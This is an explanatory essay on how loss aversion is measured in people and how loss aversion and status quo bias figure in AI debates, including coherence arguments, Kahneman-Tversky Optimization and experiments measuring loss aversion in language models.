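The lowest figure comes from the same data as the highest. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the estimates that Brown and colleagues had collected. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that where gains and losses were equal in size and participants did not see the bets in order, λ was 1.07 and not significantly different from 1. Brown and colleagues had concluded that few features of a study's design made much difference to the mean, so the two teams also disagree about how much design matters. A nonsignificant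 1.07 could mean mild loss aversion as easily as none. Studies that use different lists of bets may also differ in other ways, so experiments that change only the list are better evidence that design matters.

### How a list of bets can inflate λ

Researchers often measure λ with a list of bets. Each bet offers an even chance of winning a fixed amount or losing an amount that grows from one bet to the next. The point at which a person starts to refuse gives their λ. Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann used such lists in a 2020 article that defended loss aversion against its critics. In a very large sample, they found a mean λ above 1 in all their studies of bets and investments, even for losses of €2 to €7. The mean was above 2.25 in most of these studies.

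One of their lists offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. To score it, divide the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses:

- someone who refuses all four bets scores 100/10, or 10;
- someone who accepts only the $10 loss scores 4;
- someone who also accepts the $25 loss scores 2;
- someone who refuses only the $100 loss scores 1;
- someone who accepts everything scores 0.

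Suppose a person decides each answer by tossing a coin. In 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers, the person accepts a larger loss but refuses a smaller one. The researchers exclude these inconsistent sets when they calculate λ. The other five are equally likely, so the average score is (10 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5, or 3.4. Zeif and Yechiam give 3.47 because they score the fourth case as 1.33, which would be correct for a loss of $75. With either figure, people who ignored the amounts would seem to weigh losses more than three times as heavily as gains. The bias arises because three of the four losses are smaller than the gain and none is larger, so the list can measure extreme loss aversion but very little of the opposite.

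Attentive participants may also respond to the range of amounts. Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested the idea that people judge an amount by its rank among the others they have seen. If gains go up to $40 and losses only to $20, a $20 loss is the worst on offer while a $20 gain is middling, so the loss should seem bigger. In an experiment with 382 participants, the median λ was above 1 when gains covered the wider range, below 1 when losses did, and about 1 when the ranges were equal. *Revise the Belief in Loss Aversion* (2019) points out that this matters for neuroeconomics too, because experiments there often offer gains up to twice the size of the losses.

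Wording also matters. Most people turn down an even chance of winning 2,000 or losing 500 when asked whether they want to play. When Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, offered a choice between this gamble and zero for certain, 78% took the gamble. Even a λ of 2.25 predicts that people will accept the bet, so the usual refusals must have some other cause, perhaps inertia.

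### The same bets with balanced amounts

Zeif and Yechiam reran the lists from the 2020 article with people they recruited online. With the original amounts, only 22.8% of 400 participants accepted an even bet to win or lose $6. Those who saw the losses in increasing order had a mean λ of 1.59, compared with 1.32 for those who saw the same bets in random order. Zeif and Yechiam suspect that listing the losses in increasing order makes people treat the task as a multiple-choice exam, in which the bet with the smallest loss is the right answer.

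They then balanced the amounts, pairing a $6 gain with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 in random order. This time 50.7% of 401 new participants accepted the even $6 bet. The bet was the same as before, but the bets around it had changed, and half of the group now chose between the gamble and "get 0" instead of accepting or rejecting it. The new wording lowered the mean λ from 1.00 to 0.84. Further studies with balanced amounts used larger stakes or real money:

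| Even bet | Share who accepted | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $10 | 63.8% | not estimated |
| $20 | 49.8% | not estimated |
| $40 | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100 (two studies) | 27% and 33.5% | 1.45 and 1.64 |

The two results at $100 average about 1.54. The 1992 version of prospect theory doesn't predict this pattern, because it uses the same λ and the same exponent at every stake. Under that theory, anyone who refuses an even bet for $100 should also refuse one for $6.

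The acceptance rates are more reliable than the λs, because the scoring rule still distorts the averages. A person who accepts every bet on the $6 list, including the $8 loss, has a λ below 0.75. But the lowest score for anyone who refuses a bet is 0.75, so the real-money mean of 0.64 is possible only if those who accepted everything received a much lower score, such as 0. That result therefore exaggerates how much people favoured gains. At $100, the scoring exaggerates loss aversion instead. In the study that gave a mean of 1.45, the losses were $25, $50, $100, $150 and $175, and people choosing at random would average about 1.37 on that list. The other $100 study used nine losses, on which random choices would average about 1.25, and its participants averaged 1.64. Together with the low acceptance rates, these results suggest that loss aversion at $100 is real, but that its λ is below 2.25.

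The results for small stakes also have weaknesses. Most of the losses in the study with the $10 bet were between $20 and $60, so $10 may have seemed trivial by comparison. In the real-money study, participants could lose only from the $8 that the researchers had just given them, and Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge that this may not feel like losing one's own money. An acceptance rate of about 50% is ambiguous, because everyone might weigh gains and losses equally, or half might give more weight to losses and half to gains.

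Zeif and Yechiam suggest that expected utility theory could explain why people become more cautious as stakes rise. That explanation is doubtful for stakes of $100, because more than half of their participants turned down an even chance of winning $100 or losing $70. Rabin showed that concave utility of wealth cannot plausibly explain such a refusal.

Zeif and Yechiam also checked whether loss aversion in bets predicts the endowment effect. Mrkva and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.55, using a model car as the good. Zeif and Yechiam used a lottery ticket and presented the bets in random order, and found a correlation of only 0.16. Their participants asked 1.73 times as much to sell the ticket as they would pay for it, yet 52% accepted the even $6 bet. Loss aversion might still explain some of the differences between individuals, but it is hard to see how it could produce the endowment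 effect in a group that shows no loss aversion on average.

### Measuring λ without the decision weights

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, object that a person can accept an even bet and still be loss averse. The 1992 theory has separate decision weights for gains and losses, so a person with a λ of 1.25 will be indifferent to an even bet if the weights on winning and losing are 0.5 and 0.4.

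They avoid the problem with a method in which the weights cancel. In the small-stakes version, they first find the loss L that makes a person indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning €10 or losing L. They then find the sure gain g that is as good as an even chance of €10 or nothing, and the sure loss l that is as bad as an even chance of losing L or nothing. If U is the value of an amount with any loss aversion included, the three answers mean that

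w⁺U(10) + w⁻U(−L) = 0, U(g) = w⁺U(10) and U(−l) = w⁻U(−L)

It follows that the utilities of the sure gain and the sure loss are equal in size, U(g) = −U(−l), whatever the weights are. The ratio g/l is then the person's λ. For example, someone with a g of €4 and an l of €3.20 has a λ of 1.25.

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used this method with students in Rotterdam and got usable answers from 242 of them. When participants knew the odds, the median λ was 1.24 for stakes of around €10 and 1.35 for stakes 200 times as large. When they did not know the odds, the medians were 1.33 and 1.44. All four medians were significantly above 1. The differences between small and large stakes were not significant, although a separate analysis of the group's median answers did find significantly less loss aversion at small stakes. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon concluded that 2.25 is probably too high, and that a value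 around or slightly below 1.5 is more plausible.

The Rotterdam study is the best evidence for loss aversion at small stakes, but it does not account for the other results. Decision weights depend on the probability, not the amount, so they can't explain why half of Zeif and Yechiam's participants accepted an even bet at $6 but only about a third did at $100. A curve that bends differently for gains and losses could produce that change, but the exponents in Rotterdam were nearly the same for both, with medians of 0.84 and 0.82 at small stakes. The Rotterdam bets were also imaginary, and €10 may not be small enough. Ert and Erev found that 78% of people preferred getting nothing to an even bet for 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52% did for 10 shekels.

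### Who takes the bets

The two research teams asked almost the same question and got very different answers. In Rotterdam, 76% of students chose to get nothing rather than take an even €10 bet, while 63.8% of Zeif and Yechiam's online participants accepted an even $10 bet. The choice of participants may partly explain the difference. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a real-money bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60% took it, compared with only 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who predicted the results expected about 30% to accept in both groups.

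Only 39% of the representative sample of Americans preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students. The general public was therefore more cautious than students when there was nothing to lose, although it was less cautious when a loss was possible, so enjoyment of gambling alone does not explain why the Americans who took the earlier bet did so.

Chapman and colleagues also estimated λ for each person, using a program that chose each question based on the person's previous answers and included several bets that lose money on average. In three surveys of the general population, 47% to 57% of people had a λ below 1, which the researchers call loss tolerance. Among students, the figure was 16% to 32%. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks, so the measure seems to reflect behavior outside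 the survey. Participants could lose only money that the survey had given them, which may have made them readier to gamble, but a model that allowed for this fitted their choices very poorly.

Many earlier studies could not have detected loss tolerance. An influential 2011 survey of the general population reported a median λ of 2.38, but none of its 56 lotteries had a negative average payoff, so none was a bet that only a clearly loss-tolerant person would accept. However, the choice of participants can't explain all the differences in results, because Zeif and Yechiam's two groups came from the same website and their acceptance of the even $6 bet still rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

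Defenders of loss aversion can still argue that most people refuse 50-50 bets to win or lose the same amount when that amount is $40 or more, and that students show a λ above 1 at €10 when decision weights cancel. Critics can argue that online participants show no loss aversion on average for a few dollars once the amounts are balanced and in random order, although the critics' own data show it at $100. Mrkva and colleagues accepted that loss aversion, if it exists, should appear at both small and large stakes. Finding none in the $6 bets therefore counts against the theory more than the small stakes suggest, and it is no longer reasonable to assume a single λ of about 2 for everyone at every stake.

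## How do loss aversion and status quo bias enter arguments about AI?

Philosophers dispute whether a highly capable AI could have preferences that depend on a reference point. Some have also proposed a test for whether caution about a new technology is status quo bias. Computer scientists have used prospect theory to design a method for training language models, and psychologists now offer language models the kinds of bets they have long offered students.

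### Can a trader exploit loss aversion?

Some writers on AI safety argue that a sufficiently capable AI will maximise expected utility, because traders could make any other kind of agent pay for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a popular version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The usual illustration is a money pump, which Johan Gustafsson sets out trade by trade in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Someone prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. They start with A, swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a little to swap B for A, so they end up with A again and less money.

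The endowment effect does not let a trader profit by repeatedly buying an item from someone and selling it back. In one mug experiment, the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median buyer offered $2.87. If one person had both prices, a trader would have to pay at least $7.12 for the mug and could sell it back for at most $2.87, losing at least $4.25 each time. The gap may keep the owner from making some worthwhile trades, but a trader can profit this way only if the person's selling price is below their buying price.

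A reference point that moves with the wording is more dangerous. In Problems 11 and 12, most people preferred a sure 1,500 to an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 when the outcomes were gains on top of 1,000, and preferred the gamble when they were losses from 2,000. Suppose one person has both preferences and holds the gamble:

- The trader describes the gamble as 1,000 plus an even chance of 1,000 more, and offers a sure 500 in place of the chance, for a fee of 10. The person accepts and now has 1,490.
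- The trader then describes the 1,490 as 2,000 with a certain loss of 510, and offers an even chance of losing 1,010 or 10 instead, for another fee of 10. The person accepts and now has an even chance of 980 or 1,980.

This is the original gamble minus 20, and the trader can begin again from 980. The 1992 formula, with equal decision weights, predicts both swaps. The sure gain of 490 has a value of 233, compared with 218 for the gamble it replaces. The sure loss of 510 has a value of −543, compared with −515 for the gamble, fees included. λ multiplies both loss values, so the pump would work even if λ were 1.

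Loss aversion can also create a money pump without a curved value function. Suppose that losses count double and value is otherwise proportional to money. A person holds an even chance of ending up with 900 or 1,150. Measured from 1,000, this is an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 150, with a value of −25, so the person will pay 5 to swap it for a sure 1,000. If the reference point then moves to 890, the remaining 995 is a sure gain of 105. Paying another 5 to swap back would leave an even chance of 890 or 1,140, which is a gain of nothing or 250 and has a value of 125. The person therefore swaps back and holds the original gamble again, but is 10 poorer.

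Both pumps depend on the victim accepting each new description. An agent that always measured gains and losses from the same level of wealth would rank final outcomes in one fixed way, so redescribing them would not change its choices. If it also weighted outcomes by their probabilities, it would maximise expected utility, with a utility function that has a kink at that level. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to expect capable agents to have stable reference points, but not a reason to expect them to weigh losses and gains equally.

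Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show an agent must act as an expected utility maximiser or risk choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not show that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything.

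One of those axioms is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Gal's mug owners violate it because they have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7. Such a person might swap $5 for a mug and then the mug for $4, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up $5 for the mug would refuse to trade the mug for $4. This never means acting against a preference, because the person did not prefer $4 to the mug. The agent does have to remember what it has turned down.

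Critics replied that the established theorems are about a kind of coherence, whatever Thornley calls them. That is fair, but it does not show that agents with incomplete preferences must lose money. Bales also concludes, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails. Thornley sees a practical benefit in this, because designers who don't have to assume complete preferences have more room to build a useful agent that does not resist being shut down.

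### Is caution about technology status quo bias?

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They were writing about technologies that might raise human intelligence, which many people oppose. The test has four steps:

1. Find someone who thinks that increasing some quantity, such as average intelligence, would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also be bad.
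3. If they say yes, ask why the present level should happen to be better than the levels on either side.
4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord accepted that there can be good reasons to prefer the status quo. Evolution may have tuned the quantity, the change itself may be costly, or its results may be too risky. To check whether such reasons explain a person's view, they added a double reversal test. Suppose that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe treatment would raise it by the same amount. Most people would favour the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless they undo the treatment. Someone who would not undo it has reason to favour raising intelligence even if there had never been a chemical.

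Jacob Nebel defended some preference for the status quo in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). If rationality only requires people to act consistently on their own desires, it is hard to see why wanting to keep things as they are would be irrational. Even if some desires are better founded than others, there may be a reason to keep valuable things that already exist rather than replace them with something slightly better. A person who would not exchange an old friend for a marginally better one is not obviously making a mistake. Someone with this view can oppose change in both directions without being confused, but only when what exists is worth preserving.

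The reversal test is of limited use in disputes about the pace of AI development. People who want development to slow down and people who want it to speed up both favor changing the current pace, so neither group fails the test. The test does apply to people who think the current pace is about right, and to people who oppose more capable systems but would also be sorry to lose the ones they have. The second group could answer that developers can release a more capable system later, but may be unable to undo the harm if they release it too early. That is the argument from risk, which has to be judged on evidence about the risk.

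A double reversal test is also possible here. If a natural disaster halved the supply of computer chips, someone who likes the current pace of AI development might subsidise research to maintain it. If they would keep the subsidy after the supply recovered, they have reason to support faster development now. Failing either test would suggest an attachment to the status quo, but would not show that loss aversion caused it, since inertia would have the same result.

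### How much loss aversion is there in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization?

Developers adjust a language model after its initial training by using people's judgements of its responses. A popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single responses marked as good or bad. Training minimises the average of a loss function:

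L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if response y to prompt x is good

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the one the model now assigns to the response divided by the one a fixed reference copy assigns to it. It is positive if training has made the response more likely. The reference point, z₀, estimates how far the model has moved from the copy overall. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly it flattens. The weight λ_y is λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones.

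The S-shape and the reference point come from prospect theory, but there is no loss aversion by default because both weights are 1. With β at 0.1, moving r for a good response from the reference point to 10 above it raises v from 0.5 to 0.73, and moving r to 10 below lowers v by the same amount, to 0.27. Raising λ_U would not quite restore Kahneman and Tversky's steeper slope for losses, because each weight depends on whether the response is good or bad, not on which side of the reference point it falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the two distinctions would coincide only once training had put every good response above the reference point and every bad one below it.

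Their advice on setting the weights favours gains. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, they recommend giving good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, though they suggest the reverse may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also trained one model with different weights and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and programming (HumanEval):

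| Weight of a bad response relative to a good one | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A loss-aversion weight of 2, close to the classic estimate for humans, gave by far the worst result on BIG-Bench Hard. Other parts of prospect theory helped. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one that was concave throughout lowered it by 11.0.

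Descriptions of the method often miss this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs up, but gives both default weights as 1. The documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, says that the weights reflect human loss aversion, but sets both to 1 and recommends changing them to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

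In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and in one case raised the GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models with DPO and a range of variants under identical conditions, and no variant was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K. KTO was slightly ahead at 1.5 billion parameters, with 51.2% to DPO's 49.1%, but behind at 7 billion, with 80.2% to 83.9%. Li used paired training data, so the study did not test KTO on unpaired feedback, where it should be most useful. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five methods on tasks that differed from the training data, and found that how developers adapted a model to the new task often mattered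 more than the method.

Researchers still extend KTO. *MR-Align* (2025) extends it to factual accuracy in reasoning models, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) to a different type of language model. KTO's first author has since turned to another part of prospect theory, the way people misjudge probabilities. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) start from the finding that training on a model's own fresh responses generally works better than training on a fixed set, as KTO usually does. They attribute the difference partly to this misjudgment, which KTO had ignored. When they built probability weighting into KTO and similar methods, training on good-quality fixed data matched training on fresh responses.

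### Are language models loss averse?

Language models show little loss aversion in most recent measurements. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between sure amounts and 50-50 gambles, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% when it was worth less. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found similarly little loss aversion in a small Qwen3 model that reasons in writing before it answers, but when they told it to feel fear, it refused every bet that could lose money.

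Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, report a much wider range of λ, from 0.01 to 4.00 across seven models. These extremes are poor evidence about preferences. Two models had a λ of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of irregular choices. Prospect theory fitted two of the seven models badly, including one of these. The 4.00 came from GPT-5 Mini. Reasoning models tend to calculate expected values, but Wang and colleagues had forbidden GPT-5 Mini and one other reasoning model to do so.

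The pattern was different when Marks and Vollberg asked the models how good or bad single outcomes would feel. Eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale, but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The extra weight on gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. A model's ratings of feelings are therefore a poor guide to what it will choose.

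Qwen3 also named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them reluctant to ask for much. If the model acted on those prices, a trader could buy an object from it, sell it back for more and keep the difference.

Framing can have large effects on AI models' choices, but the effects depend on the story. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices with equal average payoffs, described either as chances to gain or as chances to prevent a loss. In a story about a sports final, the models chose the riskiest strategy 85.6% of the time in the loss version and 0.8% in the gain version. In a story about changing careers, they were more cautious in the loss version. The effects vanished when Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics,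 without the stories. The sports result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the team was 15 points behind in the loss version and level in the gain version, and a losing team has good reason to gamble. The study doesn't measure λ, the loss aversion coefficient, because no option combined a possible gain with a possible loss.

Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that a model's λ can change with the text it is given. They offered GPT-4o a series of 50-50 bets to win $6 or lose between $2 and $10, in 100 separate sessions for each condition. With no other text, its mean λ was 1.09. Under their scoring rule, a model that takes every bet with a positive average payoff, accepting losses up to $5 but refusing a loss of $6, scores about the same, at 1.10. When they told GPT-4o to answer using only the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports a human λ of almost 2, its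 λ rose to 1.79. With the full paper, it was 1.52. With the abstract of Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis, which found almost no loss aversion in people, it was 1.04. A Qwen2.5 model moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 with the reanalysis to 1.17 with the meta-analysis.

The instruction to use only the abstract complicates the result, because GPT-4o may have taken it as a request to answer as the people in the abstract would. In another of their experiments, which did not include that instruction, the models read about an invented study in which people had been either loss averse or the opposite, then chose for themselves. Qwen2.5's λ was 1.74 after it read that people were loss averse and about 0.93 after it read the opposite. The size of the invented study, 43 participants or 10,583, made almost no difference.

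These results are a serious problem for researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human participants. A researcher could get an answer close to either side's estimate of human loss aversion by choosing which paper to put in the prompt. Even without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's 1.09 doesn't support the critics who put the human figure at 1.07, because a model can reach it by calculating expected value. Models that follow expected value so closely also fail to reproduce the differences between people. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys of the general population, roughly half of people were loss tolerant. Before relying on simulated participants, researchers would need to check them against real ones on the same bets, worded the same way.

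A model's lack of loss aversion also matters when it acts on someone's behalf. Marks and Vollberg point out that the trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. An agent that maximises average returns will take risks that a loss-averse customer would refuse, while an agent given an average λ from the literature would not suit a loss-tolerant customer.
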